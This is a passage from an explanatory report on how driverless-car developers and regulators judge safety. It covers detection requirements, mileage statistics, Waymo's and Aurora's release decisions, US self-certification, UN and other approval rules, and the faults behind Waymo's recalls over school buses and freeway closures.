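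The last step is the weak one because, as with traffic lights, a per-frame rate doesn't show whether errors persist from one frame to the next. A network that misses signs in a random 5% of frames loses only a few frames of each sign, so the car still stops. A network that misses one sign in 20 in every frame, perhaps because a tree half covers it, also detects signs in 95% of frames. Both networks meet the requirement, but only the first is safe. A per-frame requirement for detecting pedestrians has the same gap, so engineers should also limit how many people the system may miss in every frame.

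Hawkins's example also allows the network to report a stop sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that could still mean almost 360 false reports an hour, so other parts of the system have to filter them out. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. According to UL Solutions, a consultancy, the document also covers confidence in the software tools used to build the model.

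UL 4600 is the broadest of the four. It requires developers to address even hazards excluded from the operational design domain. For example, if a car is not meant to drive in snow, the safety case still has to explain what happens when unforecast snow falls during a trip, and why stopping in the lane would be rare enough to be acceptable (UL, 2023). But the standard doesn't cover how much risk is acceptable to society. None of the four documents sets a minimum detection rate for pedestrians, so the developer has to choose one and defend it.

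### How many miles it would take

The most direct evidence of safety is a long distance driven without a serious crash. If deaths happen at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, its death rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

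NHTSA estimates that about 1.2 people died per 100 million miles of driving in the United States in 2024, and about 1.1 in 2025. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles (3 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million) without a death to show that its death rate is no worse than the 2025 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

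Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test:

| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of no death in 273 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as the human rate | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One-fifth of it | 55% |
| One-tenth of it | 74% |

One death raises the distance needed to about 430 million miles, but it does not prove that the fleet is dangerous. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.7 billion miles at the human rate. The national death rate is a rough comparison for a taxi fleet because it includes motorways, old cars and drunk drivers.

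No developer can collect enough direct evidence about deaths before release. Less serious crashes are more frequent, so evidence about them comes sooner. For example, 3 million miles without a given kind of crash is enough to show, with about 95% confidence, that it happens no more than once in a million miles. But a system may have few minor crashes and still fail badly in the rare situations that kill people, so a low rate of minor crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths.

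Software updates make the problem worse because, strictly speaking, miles driven on an old version are evidence only about that version. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a month and gets a new version every month. Even if no one dies, each version's own miles can rule out only death rates above 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate.

Most of the car's behaviour stays the same between versions, so the earlier miles should not all be discarded. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo's engineers also use driving data from earlier approved versions if those data are still relevant to how the new version behaves. It is hard to decide how relevant they are. If a fleet has 200 million old miles without a death, and its engineers count each as half a mile, adding 5 million new miles without a death gives an upper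 limit of 2.9 deaths per 100 million miles. But the data don't show that half is the right weight. A repair to the parking software probably changes nothing on the open road, whereas retraining the detector can change which pedestrians it misses. Running the new version on old recordings and a fixed set of scenarios can expose some of these changes, within the limits of simulation.

Component results offer a shorter route. Suppose that:

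- one pedestrian steps into the car's path every 1,000 miles;
- the system detects 1 in 10,000 of them too late;
- half of the late detections end in a collision;
- 5% of the collisions are fatal.

Multiplying these gives 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the human rate for all causes. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 encounters without a late detection to show that late detections are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Simulations, recordings and track tests can supply most of these encounters.

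This method needs fewer miles but more assumptions. If a pedestrian steps out every 100 miles in a busy city, the estimate rises to 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The 30,000 encounters must also resemble real ones, and variations on a few scripted scenes don't count as independent. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its main test drives, but by the same statistics it could still fail in up to 11% of similar ones. Each figure in the calculation needs its own evidence, so a safety case lists the assumptions as well as the tests.

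### How developers decide

Standards usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition that doesn't specify how much risk is unreasonable. Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how a company should prove its readiness. Favarò and colleagues describe the twelve criteria that Waymo uses, which are grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation |
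| Driving | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, road rules, interactions with vulnerable road users, high-severity risks |
| Handling problems | Worst-case estimates for software bugs, risk management, monitoring in the field |

None of the twelve criteria is a score for perception. A detector's weaknesses count only if they have effects such as simulated collisions or an unmet safety requirement. The collision-avoidance criterion is the comparison with NIEON, the model of an attentive driver. To predict collision risk, engineers combine simulations with data on collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier service. They then compare the expected rate per million miles with a human benchmark at each level of severity.

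The criterion for impeded progress limits improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, so a planner can't pass the other criteria just by rarely moving. For high-severity risks, the team tracks how quickly it is discovering new kinds of dangerous scenario. If new ones keep appearing at a steady rate, many more are probably still unknown, a problem that ISO 21448 addresses. Engineers judge each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly do, even if it has caused none so far.

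The specialist in charge of each method then writes a report and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board approves both the targets and the release. The company fixes the targets before each evaluation, so a team can't lower one after a disappointing result without getting approval again.

Approval also specifies which weather and roads the release covers, how fast the software rolls out across the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how those miles are divided among cities. The mileage limit caps the expected harm even if the risk estimate is too low. For example, if the true rate were 3 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over 2 million miles would be 0.06.

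Favarò and colleagues say that the board combines the criteria qualitatively, so no single one automatically decides the outcome. They say that one failing indicator seldom amounts to unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked or restricted releases. This approach is sensible where the measures overlap and are uncertain, but an outsider who knew all twelve results could not work out whether the release should have gone ahead.

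Aurora promised not to start driverless service until it had closed its safety case. The case breaks the claim that the company's trucks are safe into smaller claims under five headings, and closing it means having evidence for every claim. Aurora reported that the case was 97% closed at the end of October 2024. That figure measures completed work, not safety, and the last 3% may well include the hardest claims. The company started service in April 2025, and Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* states that it based the decision on the safety case.

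Aurora writes a separate safety case for each use. While a human operator sits in the truck, the case includes claims about hiring and training operators and about how easily they can take over. The case for a driverless truck replaces these with other claims, for example that the truck can stop safely when something fails. If dirt blocks a sensor, the truck has to notice, try to clean it with air and washer fluid, and pull over if that doesn't work. Removing the operator also changes the whole argument for the pedestrian detector, because a driver's attention no longer counts as protection.

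A board of leaders from across the company oversees safety at Motional, another developer of driverless cars. The company says it bases each step towards driverless operation on evidence from public roads, closed tracks and simulation, and lets employees raise safety concerns anonymously (Motional, 2026).

Industry practice is less uniform than these documents may suggest. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found no common rule for when testing is sufficient. Participants mentioned collision avoidance, accuracy thresholds, scenario coverage and certification results. Some also relied on data saturation, which means driving until the system stops behaving unexpectedly. One participant stressed how hard it is to know how much road testing is enough. Data saturation is especially weak evidence about rare events, because a hazard that occurs once in 10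 million miles will usually not appear in the first million.

### Who has to approve the vehicle

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a new vehicle before it goes on sale. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's safety standards. The agency can investigate afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but contain no general test of whether software drives safely.

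Tesla's Cybercab shows the limits of this system. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an examination the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is reviewing the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how much the certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car.

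Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, also has a vehicle without a steering wheel, but it asked NHTSA for an exemption and received one for limited commercial service in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, cautions that self-certification is the normal procedure, not a shortcut Tesla invented. The dispute is about whether a manufacturer can self-certify a car that lacks controls the standards specify. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive, but the existing standards apply until the change is final.

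Tesla has since answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its answer contains no information, as Rivers (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Even a full public answer would probably contain little about perception, because the examination concerns whether Tesla certified the car properly. A Cybercab could meet every equipment standard, including those for mirrors, and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

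Some states also require their own approval. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and in what conditions a driverless fleet may operate, and it suspended Cruise after the San Francisco crash. The Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) shows that the company also had to submit a new passenger safety plan when it expanded its operating conditions.

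The United Nations adopted its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data. The manufacturer must also document a full safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

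The rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that each country has to put the global regulation into effect through its own rule-making. American support for the text therefore does not yet oblige any American manufacturer to write a safety case.

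The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its evidence and runs its own tests. At first, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under these rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government authorises each vehicle and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. Ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from 2026.

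China requires vehicles to be approved before sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars, for use at limited speeds on specified roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Chinese representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country was preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Self-assessment and its critics

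The main objection to the American system is that the company with the most to gain from a release also judges whether the vehicle is ready. It chooses the scenarios, the simulator, the comparison driver and the pass marks, so it can make a weak system look good without falsifying anything. For example, it might base the pass mark for the pedestrian detector on what the current detector can do instead of what safe driving requires.

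Waymo's safeguards against this are partly internal. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Favarò and colleagues argue that people who are not responsible for the methods are more likely to find flaws in the argument. That is an advantage, but all of these people work for Waymo and depend on its success.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme over several months. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and the international standard ISO 15026-2. They examined how Waymo makes and manages its safety argument. An auditor can confirm that a company sets a target for late detections, collects evidence and records the result, without judging whether the target is strict enough.

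If companies published their targets, outsiders could check whether each company had met its own and whether the targets became looser over time. Favarò and colleagues leave Waymo's targets out of their paper because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use, although they point to other papers that explain how the company sets some of them. Targets from different companies may not be comparable, but outsiders could make both checks without comparing companies.

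There are also good arguments for self-assessment. Only the developer has the recordings, simulator and detailed knowledge needed to find most failures. Detailed government rules also become outdated, as the requirement for a brake pedal shows. And if a regulator published a fixed set of test scenarios, developers could tune their systems to pass it. The regulator could prevent this by keeping some scenarios secret and changing them regularly, but it would need the staff and simulators to run the tests.

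An authority that approves a vehicle still depends on evidence from the manufacturer. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping sets some specific limits that a tester can check directly, such as a minimum following distance. It also requires the system to cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), for general requirements like this one, the authority asks the manufacturer to show how its system responds in the relevant scenarios and how it evaluated them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the new UN rules but describes them as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

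Outsiders can check SMIRK's results against its requirements because the team published everything. One requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive camera frames in at most 1% of cases, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector switched on, the measured rate was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the requirement's. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements. The mismatch may be only a slip in the text, and the system runs only in simulation. In a safety case for a real car, a regulator or a competitor could spot such a slip only if the developer had published both numbers.

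## Checking the judgement against driving after release

When a company releases a driverless car, it predicts that the car will crash less often than human drivers. Crashes, recalls and complaints after release test that prediction. Waymo has by far the longest driverless record in the United States, so most of the evidence concerns its cars.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

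| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |

The approximate counts are calculated from the reductions and the numbers of crashes avoided (55 and 357), which Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for chance in Waymo's own count, with the human figure taken as exact. The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, and one more would have made it 93%. The record is also weak evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance at the 2025 national rate.

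In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which divided crashes into 11 types, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. These are the published results closest to a road test of the perception system, but they measure the performance of the whole car. A car whose detector sometimes misses people can still have a good record if it drives slowly near them.

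Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the fleet operates. They include only passenger vehicles and give more weight to the areas where the fleet drives most. Airbag and serious-injury crashes suit this method because drivers can rarely avoid reporting them. For minor-injury crashes, the researchers have to estimate how many the police never heard about.

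There are several fair objections to the comparison. Like the national death rate, the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a car that beats it is not necessarily as safe as an attentive driver in a new car. Waymo can take its fleet off the road in bad conditions, while the benchmark includes people who drove in them. Waymo also does the analysis itself, although it reports crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the crash data.

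None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. If the true human figure were half the benchmark, Waymo would still have 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 64% fewer airbag crashes. A more important limit is that the benchmark, as Waymo describes it, is for surface streets. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had some of their most persistent trouble.

### What crash reports reveal about other operators

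Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the day it happened and filed the formal report five days later.

The reports let the agency spot clusters of similar crashes and ask for more data, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from them because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove. An operator with 1,000 driverless cars might report 12 airbag crashes in a year. If each car covered 10,000 miles, the rate is 1.2 per million miles, below Waymo's human benchmark of about 1.6. If each covered 3,000 miles, the rate is 4 per million, two and a half times the benchmark.

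Raw crash totals also mislead because they include minor contacts that human drivers seldom report. Waymo estimates that 45% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Most of these cause a dent or a scratch, and Waymo says it can't estimate a human rate for them with confidence. An operator whose sensors record every touch will also look worse than one that misses the small ones.

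The reports also omit dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as the speeding in school zones alleged in the petition about Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA received the petition, which linked to three videos as evidence, on September 23, 2026, and opened its evaluation on October 9. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. Its claims remain allegations, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it and investigate. Even if all three videos are accurate, they can't establish how often the cars speed past schools.

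### What the recall filings blame

A recall filing gives more detail about specific faults, because the company has to describe the defect and the remedy. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a website that compiles NHTSA's records, lists six Waymo recalls from 2024 to June 2026, covering 13,057 vehicles. Most of that total is the same cars counted again, since each recall applied to nearly the whole fleet at the time. Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026.

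| Filed | Vehicles | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a telephone pole in an alley | Perception and the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | None |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove off before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | Prediction and planning |
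| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car entered a flooded road | Planning, by implication |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | None in published reports |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car responded wrongly to an officer directing traffic | None in published reports |

The pickup in the first recall was being towed facing backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software detected it but wrongly predicted that it would move in a different direction from the tow truck. In the pole recall, the perception system detected the pole, which would have counted as a success in a detection score, but rated it as something that would do little damage. Because of that rating, and because the stored map had no hard edge between the pole and the road, the car treated the space as usable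 when it pulled over.

The gates and chains recall followed 16 low-speed collisions, none of which caused injuries. The public filing describes only an increased chance of hitting such barriers. It does not show whether the cars failed to detect them, as could happen with a thin chain that returns few lidar points, or detected them but made a wrong prediction, such as expecting a gate to open.

The flood filing is clearer. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a 40-mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, so perception worked but the response was too weak. On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. It calls this an interim remedy in the filing and says it is still developing the final one.

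Less is public about the traffic-control recall. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes a collision that happened after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. One possible explanation is that the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, much as the Cruise car lost track of the woman beneath it. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6. *NHTSA Calls Out Autonomous Cars For Interfering With First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that, four months earlier, the agency had identified a pattern of such cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the industry.

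Testing missed these failures partly because Waymo's collision-avoidance test consists of conflicts that another road user causes. In most of the recalls, nobody else did anything wrong, and the car drove somewhere it should not have gone or moved when it should have waited. A test that compares the car's reactions with an attentive driver's does not cover that kind of error unless somebody writes a scenario for it.

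### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

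Waymo explained the cause in its December filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The fault required both a wrong prediction and a planner that ranked clearing the way above staying stopped.

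The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, but Waymo's checks before the software release did not catch how a new prediction method would interact with an old planning rule. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on September 22. Fleet monitoring caught the problem only after several weeks, when engineers looked into a rise in such incidents and identified the cause in October. Waymo updated every car between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

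The update made staying stopped for the bus the planner's first priority, which only works if the car recognises that the bus is loading. On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a worker in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five human drivers passed the same bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence it describes differs from the one in the recall, because the software was uncertain about the signals and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

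By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents recorded by school bus cameras, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company declined.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier remedy worked and look for the causes of later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said its software update was complete. Opening a query is not a finding against the company, and the agency has not yet blamed perception, prediction, planning or the remote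 staff. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that the public version hides the total number of incidents.

Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The update was complete only eight weeks after the first known incident. If there were 12 incidents in those eight weeks and 16 in the next 15, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly 30%. More people were also watching for incidents by then. But a 30% reduction would be a poor result for a remedy meant to stop the behaviour altogether. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus without being cited.

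### Construction zones on freeways

The June 2026 recall followed the same course faster. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception failure. It says the Bay Area cars entered the lane because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The report doesn't make clear how many of the seven cars had detected the zone and entered it anyway.

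When Waymo first filed the recall, on June 17, it promised better software and procedures only in general terms. The amended filing of July 2 lists improvements to recognition, new priorities, lower speeds where the car may be in a construction zone, and more help from remote staff. Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public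 safety. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the department believed the problem had continued despite the steps taken after May. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its cities and is still working on a remedy.

### Why a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

A crash rate averages over all driving, so it may barely reflect a fault that affects only a tiny part of it. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 50 stopped school buses a year and one pass in 500 hits a child, which gives an expected 0.1 children hit a year. Adding that to Waymo's three serious-injury crashes would barely change the 95% reduction, and the fleet would still prevent far more injuries than the fault caused. But the fault exposes children to a danger that a simple rule exists to prevent, and the company knows about it.

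Human drivers break the same rule, as the five in Austin did. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do so before deciding on the December recall, but the filing does not give the figures. The cars may well pass stopped buses less often than people do. That would be relevant to whether the fleet should operate, but the law requires a remedy for a safety defect even in a vehicle that is safer than average.

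Cars that share software can also all make the same mistake at the same place, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. The 13 construction-zone events in the June filing happened on three days. A shared fault would cause more errors as a fleet grows, because five times as many cars would meet five times as many stopped buses and closed lanes. The advantage of shared software is that one good update corrects every car. Waymo's bus update reached its whole fleet in 12 days.

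### What a fix has to show

Engineers can start by replaying the original incidents in simulation. The old software should fail on them. If it doesn't, the simulation has not reproduced the cause, and a pass by the new software is not evidence that the update works. The new software should then pass on those incidents and on others that the engineers did not use while writing the update. If they tuned it on the 12 cited bus incidents, for example, they could test it on recordings from other streets, with the bus half hidden, the sun behind the lights or an ambulance approaching. Waymo's filing says that the bus update followed "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests.

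The update must also not cause harm in other situations. The rule about priority vehicles is still needed, because a car that never moves for anyone while a bus is nearby could block a fire engine. A car that stops for every parked yellow bus, whether or not it is signalling, would hold up traffic and might be hit from behind. So the tests need examples in which the right action is to drive on.

Assessors should measure evidence from the road in encounters instead of miles. If the old software drove off early at 1 in 200 stopped buses, 600 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower than the old one. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 6,000 encounters without a failure. Errors cluster, so encounters at the same bus stop or with the same closure are not independent, and seven cars that pass one set of cones correctly provide little more evidence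 than one car.

The fleet can't count these encounters reliably by itself. A car that fails to recognise the stop signals may not log the event as an encounter with a school bus, so the worst failures would be missing from both the number of errors and the number of encounters. Bus cameras, school timetables and lists of planned road closures provide an independent count.

The published accounts of the November recall mention no closed-lane incidents between the return to freeways in late June and the end of September. If there were none, a review in September would have found three months without an incident, just before 11 incidents in six weeks. A company therefore has to track how many closures its cars met, and of what kinds, before it treats a quiet period as success. The remedy also has to cover everyone involved in the decision, including remote staff, whose answers need testing on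 the same difficult images as the software.

Until that evidence exists, keeping the cars away from the danger is the only remedy whose effect is certain, and Waymo has done this for flooded roads and for freeways. This doesn't correct the fault, so when the restriction ends it will again be uncertain whether the cars can handle the danger. California will lift its freeway ban when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, but the department has not published how many closures the cars must handle correctly first.
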